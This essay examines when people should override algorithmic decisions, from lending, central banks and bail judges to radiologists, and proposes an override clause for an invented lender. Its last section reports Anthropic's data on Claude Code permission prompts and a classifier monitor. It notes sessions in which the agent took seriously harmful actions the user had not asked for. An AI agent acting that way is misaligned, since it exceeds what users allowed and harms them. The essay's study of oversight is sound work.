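The best cap equals the average right adjustment among the applicants who receive the maximum. With a bias of 20 and a cap of 40, the underwriter gives the maximum to everyone whose right adjustment is between 20 and 60, and those adjustments average 40. With a bias of 60, the best cap is zero. The underwriter would then always choose zero, so the lender may as well forbid adjustments.

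*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) reaches a similar answer for a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does but is tempted to create surprise inflation. The law should cap inflation and let the bank choose any rate up to the cap. The cap should be lower when the temptation is stronger relative to the value of the bank's information, and past some point the bank should have no discretion.

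In the main example in Athey and colleagues' 2003 working paper, a bank with no cap would respond to its private information by exactly the right amount but would add the same unwanted inflation every time. A cap removes some of that inflation, but also some of the response. They also show that, under a condition on how the bank's information is distributed, the best rule does not depend on what the bank did in earlier periods. An economist had earlier conjectured that it would be complicated.

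The theory predicts that people will cluster at a cap, so clustering doesn't prove the cap is failing. The lender should check whether the cases at the cap turn out well enough to justify going that far. In the car-lending experiment, the underwriters' loans at the 125% limit would have done badly on that check.

### A price

An escape clause lets someone abandon a rule but imposes a penalty for it, so that they do it only when keeping the rule would be worse than the penalty. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann proposed one for central banks in 1992. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and keeps the power to override the banker if it accepts a fixed political penalty. In ordinary times, overriding isn't worth the penalty. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, explains that when a large shock comes, the banker concedes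 just enough to make an override not worthwhile, so the government gets some flexibility without ever incurring the penalty.

The invented lender could use an escape clause for skipped payments. It lets borrowers skip three payments if they bring a letter from their former employer confirming a job loss. In an ordinary month, 100 borrowers have lost their jobs but can't get the letter. As in the earlier example, saying yes to everyone would save the lender $1,000 on each of them but cost it $400 on each of 300 borrowers who could have paid. The head of collections would see the $100,000 saving at once, but the $120,000 cost would appear later, in other people's figures.

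Once during the year, a supermarket chain collapses and its personnel office shuts, so 500 borrowers can't get the letter. Waiving the letter that month saves $500,000, or $1,000 per borrower, but still costs $120,000. Suppose the lender lets the head of collections waive the letter in any month, but each time deducts $120,000 from the results that determine that person's bonus. The head of collections will then waive it only if more than 120 borrowers need the waiver.

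| Arrangement | 11 ordinary months | Month of the collapse | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waivers | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Free choice | −$220,000 | $380,000 | $160,000 |
| Waiver with a $120,000 charge | $0 | $380,000 | $380,000 |

The charge reduces a bonus calculation and costs the lender nothing. This matters because, as Obstfeld (1991) argues in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, a cost that fell on everyone would not by itself align the decision-maker's choice with what is best overall. His example of a cost to the decision-maker alone is a salary cut that goes to the government's budget.

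Obstfeld's main point, however, is that the right price may not be enough. He studies a government that has fixed its exchange rate and gives up the peg when

*g*(*φ* + *k* + *u*)² > *c*

where *u* is the shock to employment, *k* is the government's standing wish for more employment, *φ* is the devaluation people expect, *g* measures how much good a devaluation would do, and *c* is the political cost. If people expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment, so a smaller shock is enough to make the government devalue. The expectation can therefore make itself true.

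The lender has the same problem. Suppose borrowers come to expect a waiver in an ordinary month, and the 300 who could have paid stop paying in advance. Chasing each of them would cost the lender $500 and granting the waiver would cost $400, so the waiver appears to save $100 per borrower. The head of collections gains $130,000 by waiving the letter, which is more than the charge. If borrowers had expected a refusal, they would have kept paying. The gain from waiving would then have been $100,000, and the head of collections would have refused.

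In this example, the lender could solve the problem by raising the charge to $200,000. Obstfeld doubts that governments know enough about the economy to get the figure right. He expresses losses as the percentage by which shocks would have to grow to do the same harm under ideal policy. In one of his examples, the loss is 87% if the escape clause works as intended and 100% under a permanent peg. With the same political cost but worse expectations, the loss can reach 329%, and the government devalues almost every time.

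A fixed charge also penalises waivers that everyone later agrees were right. Lohmann's solution is an audience that knows enough to excuse them. From 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced an annual target for money supply growth. It regularly missed the target and explained why to a small group of specialists, and its reputation did not suffer. Voters could have punished it more severely, but few would have followed the explanation. At the lender, a credit committee that reads the evidence could cancel the charge after a justified waiver.

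Mihov and Sibert object that Lohmann's strongest results require a government that can precisely choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override. They propose a two-member committee with overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation. Others would like to respond to shocks, but when they are new they may vote for zero to build a reputation for toughness. The benefit of responding grows with the square of the shock, so these new members hold back when the shock is small and respond when it is large. If the two members disagree, the committee makes about 29% of the full response. Under a wide range of assumptions, this does better than either a strict rule or a single policymaker with full discretion, and nobody has to define an emergency. It works only because the public sees the votes and each new member stays for a second period, when a reputation for toughness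 is useful.

### A quota

A lender could instead give each underwriter a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this with a caseworker who allocates places in housing for homeless people. By default, each place goes to the neediest household. An override gives it to another household that would benefit more. The caseworker has a limited number of overrides and should use one when

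Δ ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

where Δ is the gain from overriding now, *τ* is the number of periods left, *k* is the number of overrides left, and *V* is the total welfare the caseworker can expect from then on. The right-hand side is what the override would be worth if the caseworker kept it.

Suppose an underwriter has one override to use over two days, and each day there is a 50% chance of a case where it would help. If a useful override saves $1,000 on average, keeping it for the second day is worth $500, so the underwriter should use it on the first day for any saving above $500. If every useful override saves exactly $1,000, the underwriter should use it at the first opportunity. But if 95% of them save $200 and 5% save $16,200, the average is still $1,000, and the underwriter should pass up the $200 cases on the first day. Multiplying all the amounts by ten would change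 none of these choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that how often to override depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

The researchers compare the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgment, so the researchers inferred the usual practice by fitting a short decision tree to 34 facts about each household, and counted departures from it as overrides. Emergency shelter was the ordinary placement, and transitional housing was scarcer and offered more support. After a week in which 4.4 more households than usual had left transitional housing, the odds of a downgrade from transitional housing to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of an upgrade were 10% higher, though that result is statistically weak. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

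The model predicts early use of overrides when gains are all of similar size, which fits the Monday pattern. But households that waited over the weekend may have been harder cases, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. The caseworkers also had no official quota, and the researchers couldn't observe how much each override helped. The records support the modest claim that people override more freely when they have room to.

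A quota on overrides makes most sense where each override uses up something scarce, such as a bed. For a lender, it has two drawbacks. Unused overrides expire at the end of the month, so underwriters will use any left over on trivial cases. The quota will also run out fastest when the score is least accurate, for example after a plant closes.

### What banking rules require

Banking rules focus on who may override and what records the bank keeps. The strictest cover the ratings that large banks give borrowers to calculate how much capital the banks need. The Basel Framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements, requires a bank to identify the staff who approve overrides of a model's rating and to track the performance of overridden ratings separately. Staff who combine their judgment with a model must consider relevant information that the model leaves out, and the bank must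 have written guidance on how to combine the two. For loans to companies, someone who doesn't directly gain from the loan must complete or approve the rating.

*Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, makes banks document when staff may override the procedure. Banks must then analyse how each person's overridden loans performed. This would expose an underwriter whose overrides keep failing, even if the bank's overrides do well on average.

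Both sets of rules cover changes to a model's inputs as well as to its output. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) sets out European guidelines that list these two kinds of change separately, along with the judgment used in scoring qualitative items. An underwriter who raises an applicant's recorded income from $3,000 to $3,600 a month may turn a refusal into an approval, and a log of changed decisions would not show it.

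US guidance on models is now much less demanding. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 text, which replaced the 2011 guidance, mentions overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses when a model no longer performs as expected. The choice depends on the bank's own policy. A bank that buys a model can use its own monitoring to support an overlay. The text doesn't specify who should approve an overlay or when it should end, and it doesn't cover single-case overrides. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices.

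On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded the 1997 credit-scoring guidance that had warned about excessive overrides. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI and leaves their controls to each bank's own risk management. The OCC reports that the agencies plan to request information on how banks use these systems. A US lender that lets an AI agent decide loans will therefore find no instructions there on when staff should overrule the agent.

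### An override clause for the lender

The invented lender could adopt the following clause for the 8,500 applications a month that its software decides.

*1. An underwriter may change the software's decision only if (a) the credit record belongs to someone else, (b) the applicant's job is about to end, or (c) another fact bears on repayment, the score does not use it, and a colleague can check it. The underwriter attaches the evidence.*

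Grounds (a) and (b) are quick to check. Ground (c) is there because the list can't be complete. It excludes missed payments, which the score already counts, and general impressions, which a colleague can't check. The lender gives up some soft information this way.

*2. The underwriter may add up to 40 points to a score, and may approve the loan if the total reaches 600. The underwriter may refuse an applicant at any score.*

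Underwriters already decide applications that score from 600 to 699, so this extends their authority down to 560. The applicant with the mixed-up record qualifies at 590, but someone at 540 with the same problem has to wait for the bureau to correct the record. Refusals have no points limit because commission doesn't encourage them, but they need the same grounds and evidence, which gives some protection against prejudice.

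*3. A named credit officer who earns nothing from the loan must approve the override before it takes effect.*

Unlike a pilot in an emergency, the lender has time for this.

*4. The underwriter earns no commission on a loan that needed an override to be approved.*

This is the price. It removes the reward for stretching a ground and costs an underwriter little when the ground is real.

*5. If underwriters make more than 170 overrides in a month, or more than 20 for the same reason, the head of credit reviews the procedure within five working days. Underwriters may continue to override during the review.*

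The limit of 170 overrides is 2% of the decisions. Exceeding it triggers a review but doesn't block further overrides, so nobody has a reason to save them up or use up leftovers, and they are still available when a plant closes. Twenty overrides for the same reason suggest that the lender needs an overlay, which the head of credit should approve openly.

*6. The lender records the original score, any input the underwriter changed, the ground, the evidence and both names. It reports the results of these loans separately for each underwriter and each credit officer.*

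A changed input counts as an override unless it only corrects a typing error. Without the second name, the lender couldn't tell a careful credit officer from one who signs everything.

*7. Grounds (a) and (b) lapse after a year unless the head of credit renews them.*

If the lender starts asking every applicant about their job, the score can use the answer, and ground (b) becomes unnecessary. Lohmann recommends building institutions with a *Sollbruchstelle*, the German engineering term for a part that breaks first under stress and is cheap to replace. The expiry date similarly lets the lender remove a ground that has stopped working and leave the rest of the clause unchanged.

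## Overriding the procedure in a single case

An underwriter working under this clause has a decision from the software and a fact that seems to contradict it. The clause may allow an override, but whether it is a good idea depends on how likely the software is to be wrong given that fact, and on how much harm would come from wrongly overriding the decision or wrongly following it.

### The broken-leg case

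In Paul Meehl's example of a justified override, as retold in Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer*, a model predicts a 90% chance that someone will see a film on Friday night. You then learn that the person is in hospital with a broken leg. The model has no variable for broken legs, so you should ignore its prediction. Meehl had compiled the early evidence that formulas predict at least as well as clinicians, but he accepted that people can be very good at noticing the unusual.

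The override is sound because the fact is absent from the model, rare, decisive and easy to verify. Its absence from the model matters most, because Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, qualify the general finding in favour of formulas with "when based on the same evidence". An underwriter who only rereads what the software has already scored will usually do no better than the software.

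A score can also partly reflect a fact that the form doesn't ask about. Suppose an underwriter learns that an applicant was seriously ill last winter. The score has no input for illness, but it is already lower because of the two payments the applicant missed while ill. Taking off more points for the illness would count some of the same risk twice.

Rarity matters because a formula can account only for facts that appear often enough in past cases. Common facts belong in the formula, and people easily misuse them. The 90% in Meehl's example is an average over rainy and dry Fridays, so someone who lowers the forecast when it rains must also raise it when it's dry. Otherwise, their forecasts will be too low on average.

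A reviewer doesn't have to weigh a decisive fact against everything else, a step Dawes found that experts do badly. When predicting whether someone will go to the cinema, the reviewer can ignore how much they like films if their leg is in a cast, but not if they are only tired.

Verifying the reason for an override helps protect against mistaking an impression for a fact. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, separates useful information that a judge may see and an algorithm can't, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. A judge may find it hard to tell remorse from demeanour. A colleague could confirm the tattoo but would have to take the judge's word for the remorse.

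### When an override is worth it

Few real cases are as clear as a broken leg. Usually the reviewer has a signal, meaning some evidence that the model is wrong, which may be misleading. The reviewer should override when

P(model wrong | signal) × *M* > P(model right | signal) × *W*

where *M* is the cost of letting a model's error stand, *W* is the cost of overriding an output that was right, and the vertical bar means "given". If *p* is the probability that the model is wrong given the signal, the condition becomes *p* > *W*/(*M* + *W*).

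Suppose a model errs in 10% of cases. A reviewer flags 60% of its errors and 10% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the case | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Reviewer doesn't flag it | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 flags, 60 (40%) are right. Overriding every flagged case corrects 60 errors and creates 90, so it saves money only if a model error costs more than 90/60 = 1.5 times as much as a wrong override. If each costs $1,000, the overrides lose $30,000. If a model error costs $2,000 and a wrong override costs $1,000, they save $30,000.

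This reviewer is six times as likely to flag an error as to flag a correct output. Because the model's correct outputs outnumber its errors nine to one, the odds that a flagged output is wrong are only 6 × 1/9, or two to three.

The same reviewer becomes less useful as the model improves. If the model erred in only 2% of cases, the reviewer would flag 12 errors and 98 correct outputs, and overriding the flagged outputs would be worthwhile only if a model error did more than eight times as much harm as a wrong override. An organisation that installs a better model but keeps overriding as before may therefore lose part of the improvement.

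Reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of a reviewer's flags more than catching the remaining errors does. With the original model, if a reviewer caught all 100 errors but still flagged 90 correct outputs, 53% of their flags would be right. If they still caught only 60 errors but cut the false alarms from 90 to 18, 77% would be right.

A reviewer can cut false alarms by checking the evidence behind each flag. Suppose documents support 30 of the 150 flags, and 27 of those are right, while the other 120 rest on impressions, and only 33 of those are right. If either kind of mistake costs $1,000, acting on only the documented flags gains $24,000, but acting on all 150 loses $30,000. The reviewer should apply the test to each kind of signal separately, because one kind can be reliable even when the average over all flags is poor.

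At the invented lender, a default costs $12,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $500, so the test gives the same break-even rate of 4%. The underwriter should refuse an applicant the software approved if the risk of default is above 4%, and should approve one the software refused only if the risk is below 4%.

The applicant who scored 720 and is about to lose her job would normally have a 2% risk of default. If one in ten people in her position defaults, the lender should refuse her, even though the other nine would have repaid. The lender should still refuse an applicant who scored 590 and whom the underwriter thinks 90% likely to repay, because it loses an average of $750 on each such applicant it approves. The applicant whose record the bureau mixed up passes the test if her own record would have scored 720, since she is then 98% likely to repay.

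The $500 includes only the lender's loss. An applicant who needs a car to get to work loses more from a wrong refusal, and if the lender added $2,000 for that loss, the threshold for refusing would rise from 4% to about 17%. But this is a reason to change the cut-off for everyone. An underwriter who applies their own view of the costs to one file is changing the lender's rule, as with the excused missed payments.

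### Why people see broken legs too often

Every file contains something unusual if you look for it, but most unusual details have little to do with the outcome. An essay in Behavioral Scientist argues that people given the power to correct a model end up "seeing broken legs everywhere".

One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than the person does. The name comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In an experiment described in Behavioral Scientist, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how well MBA students would do, using data such as undergraduate scores, interview ratings and work experience. The participants first practised and saw an algorithm's practice answers, which were generally far better than their own. They could then use the algorithm for the real predictions, where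 accuracy earned them money, but most didn't and earned less as a result.

Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that the participants dwelt on the algorithm's apparently stupid mistakes and paid less attention to their own more frequent ones. The participants had never met the students, so they knew no exceptional facts about them that would have justified overriding the algorithm.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This is compatible with the result of the MBA experiment, because those participants compared the algorithm with their own judgment, rather than with another adviser, and had watched it fail. A reviewer who can override a model is in a similar position to the MBA participants, since the alternative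 is the reviewer's own opinion and the model's past errors are easy to remember.

People may also overrate their own evidence without thinking badly of the model. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they were underconfident in the AI. If this holds elsewhere, showing reviewers their own accuracy will help more than showing them the model's.

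Strong experts can be especially prone to overriding a procedure too often. In freestyle chess, players may consult several programs during a game. Two American amateurs won the first tournament in 2005. An essay in Behavioral Scientist attributes some notable failures by grandmasters to confidence that led them to overrule the programs too often. The best freestyle players did so only a handful of times a game. Chess is a hard test for human reviewers because a player never has information about the position that the program lacks.

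### Judges who had useful information and judges who didn't

Bail judges have private information, and Angelova and colleagues found that judges differ in how they use it. Only about 10% of the judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The algorithm gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. Broken-leg cases are far too rare to explain an override rate above half. But a judge who agrees with the algorithm about every defendant's risk can still override it, because they prefer to release more or fewer people than its designers did. In the override test, such a judge puts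 different values on *M* and *W*. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as lenders don't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift. Because the judges saw similar defendants, the results of the most lenient judges indicate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The researchers plotted defendants' misconduct rate under each judge against that judge's release rate and extended the line to 100% release.

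By this estimate, 14.7% of defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the judges had released everyone. Among those they did release, the rate was 15.9%. Overall, the judges' choices were no better than releasing everyone, and possibly worse. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could be due to chance, but useful selection should have produced a clearly lower rate than releasing everyone.

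Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of six pretrial risk tools. Given one defendant who would go on to misbehave and one who wouldn't, the tools ranked them correctly between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges therefore had plenty of the algorithm's errors to correct, but reviewers can improve on a model only if they can tell which of its outputs are wrong.

To find out what the better judges did, Angelova and colleagues put the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm in a weaker group and all the others in a better group. The better group can include judges who were probably slightly worse than the algorithm, so it is not the same as the 10% who beat it. On average, the better group lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, and the weaker group raised it by 3.5.

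Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way. For each group, the researchers built a model that imitated its decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed about equally well. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they used helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, as Dawes found for most experts.

The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see much of what the judges knew. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a good predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing than the better judges to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult, or for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat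 to a victim, although these facts did predict misconduct. An out-of-state address looks like a broken leg because it is easy to check and makes it easy to imagine the defendant skipping town.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave less weight to race when deciding whether to require money for bail, and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. They were also more likely to order supervision before trial or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. Some of their advantage may therefore come from reducing the risk rather than predicting it. An underwriter could similarly reduce risk by asking for a larger deposit.

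Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime after being released, usually by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, while the better judges' rate did not change significantly. Across all judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people the algorithm rated low-risk, and misconduct among those released barely changed. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

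The differences between judges were fairly stable. If a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases, it was on average 0.69 points above in the second half. An organisation could therefore use past overrides to learn whom to trust with future ones. But a better algorithm would leave fewer judges worth trusting. When Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with a more sophisticated algorithm, the share who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

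### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Radiologists also know things that an image-reading AI doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is likely. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI in their experiment saw only the X-ray. (Nikhil Agarwal, who led this work, is not the Agarwal of the bank-examiner study.)

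In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read the X-rays of past patients. Some X-rays came with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both, and some with neither. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Those specialists could be wrong, but most of the conditions have no definitive test.

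In the latest version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had both useful predictions from the AI and useful information it lacked, but failed to combine them.

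Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped when radiologists would have been unsure on their own, and did harm when radiologists would have been confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

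log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give full weight to both the AI's evidence (*b* = 1) and their own (*d* = 1). The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of that weight (*b* = 0.26) and their own evidence nearly all of it (*d* = 0.88).

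Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, which is odds of one to four. The AI then gives a prediction that is nine times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds should become nine to four, a probability of 69%. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist ends up at about 34%.

Giving the AI too little weight would waste some of its value, but it wouldn't make the radiologists less accurate than they were without it. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow makes a radiologist think this patient has a 50% chance of it. The AI puts the chance at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist takes it as further support and raises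 the estimate. But the AI's 30% already takes the shadow into account, so it may be a reason to lower the estimate. In 22.5% of the readings, this mistake moved the radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction, and the AI's help increased their error.

The lender's underwriters can make the same mistake. An underwriter who sees high debts in a file and then a low score may feel that the score confirms the worry, when the debts caused the low score.

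Given these mistakes, the researchers worked out the best way to divide cases between the AI and the radiologists, assuming that the AI was free and a radiologist's reading cost $10. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If it cost enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases and decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The lender also divides cases this way when it sends middling scores to an underwriter.

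It is less clear whether people should see the AI's prediction. In Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checking study, the best policy also automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, but it showed them the prediction. Showing it brought a negligible gain once the AI was handling the confident cases.

### Averaging where a correction is needed

A reviewer who disagrees with a model may be tempted to choose a prediction between the model's and their own. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this habit "naïve advice-weighting". People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

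Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and the manager guesses 140. The manager's figure is probably better if it is based on a rival shop having just closed, but the algorithm's is probably better if the manager only had a hunch. A manager who always splits the difference orders 120 in both cases, which is too few in the first and too many in the second.

In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people an algorithm's demand predictions for 20 products and asked them to make their own. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed the algorithm too closely when they had valuable information it lacked, and not closely enough when they didn't.

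Telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, cut the error by 25%. In another experiment, the researchers cut the error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm.

For the lender, this means an underwriter should start from the score and ask how many points the new fact is worth. Without a fact that the score leaves out, the right adjustment is zero. If an applicant scores 590 and the underwriter's overall impression is "more like 650", that impression alone does not justify raising the score to 620. If there is such a fact, the adjustment should reflect only that fact, and it may use all 40 points the clause allows. The lender should also give every underwriter a list of the score's inputs, which takes almost no effort.

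### Why the results differ

People are best at overriding a procedure when they have good information the procedure lacks and its own data is poor. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes an example from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a software glitch caused the system to display wrong scores for some reports. The staff didn't know this, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

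The hotline staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so what they knew could contradict a badly wrong score. The finding shows that they could resist such errors. It is weaker evidence about ordinary overrides, where the reviewer disagrees with a score that is working as designed.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool that chose which products to stock. Overall, the overrides lowered profits by about 6%. They raised profits on newer products with growing sales, for which the tool had little history, and lowered them on established ones. The merchants' knowledge was presumably useful in both cases, but for established products the sales record already contained most of it.

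Incentives change how a reviewer acts on a given signal. Suppose a model error and a wrong override each cost an organisation $1,000. The reviewer should then override whenever the model is more likely wrong than right. But if the reviewer also expects blame for a wrong override, minds it as much as a $2,000 loss, and expects none for leaving a model error alone, they will override only once they are 75% sure the model is wrong. Commission pushes an underwriter the other way, towards approving too readily.

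Research on bail suggests that blame affects judges. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This is consistent with the recommendation reducing the blame judges expect, since a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the release turns out badly.

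Public pressure can make people follow a procedure more often without making their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

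Rewarding accuracy directly made no significant difference in the radiology experiment, where some participants could earn a $120 bonus. Lack of effort wasn't causing the radiologists' mistakes. Better incentives can stop an underwriter from exaggerating facts about an applicant, but they won't help anyone recognise evidence that the score already includes.

Experience is a weaker guide to who overrides well than organisations tend to assume. Years on the bench did not predict which bail judges were good at overriding. Among the radiologists, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit from using it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 reanalysis by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy benefited more.

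People learn little from their overrides if they never find out how the cases turned out. A bail judge may not hear what happened to a defendant after release, so Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about defendants who later miss court or commit new offences. The lender's underwriters may not learn how their cases turned out either.

The lender could therefore choose who may override by testing judgment instead of counting years of service. It could reuse its test on closed files, this time asking each underwriter to estimate the probability of default for several hundred loans. If about one in ten of the loans an underwriter rated at 10% had defaulted, that underwriter would have a realistic sense of what they know. An underwriter would be refusing good borrowers over irrelevant details if the loans they rated at 10% had defaulted no more often than the rest.

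## Keeping human review from becoming automatic approval

An underwriter with good judgment still has to notice which files need it. Suppose the invented lender now has an underwriter confirm every automatic approval before it takes effect. Of every 1,000 approvals, 5 contain a mistake that a careful reader would find, such as a payslip in someone else's name, and each missed mistake would cost the lender $12,000. The underwriter reads the first file closely, finds nothing wrong and approves it. There is a 61% chance that the next 100 files contain no mistakes, in which case reading them would only delay the approvals. After a few weeks, the underwriter is skimming and misses a bad payslip.

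The lender can make this worse by measuring the wrong thing. The table compares an underwriter who approves 1,000 files unread with one who reads them all, catches most of the mistakes and stops 1% of the good applications.

| | Approves everything unread | Reads every file |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Good applications wrongly stopped | 0 of 995 | 10 of 995 |
| Correct decisions | 995 | 989 |
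| Cost of wrong decisions | $60,000 | $17,000 |

If the lender ranked its underwriters by their share of correct decisions, the underwriter who approves files without reading them would rank first. The approval rate is no better a measure, because even the careful underwriter approves 986 of the 1,000 files.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, like an underwriter who never opens the payslip. In a commission error, a person follows the system despite evidence against it, like an underwriter who sees the wrong name on the payslip but approves the loan because the score is 780. Green cites research finding that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the system.

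The number of requests can also wear people down, whether or not they trust the system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The article announces that a classifier that blocks actions it flags as dangerous will replace most of the prompts, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The 97% figure alone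 doesn't show that human approval works badly, since most of the actions were probably safe.

Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). At the testers' rate, more than four of the lender's five mistakes would be approved.

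The classifier stopped 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding a tester's review to every command would have raised the total to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

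The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Anthropic did not randomly assign these users to the two modes, and an AI model graded the harm.

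Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Asking for approval too often can therefore leave an organisation with less review than asking rarely.

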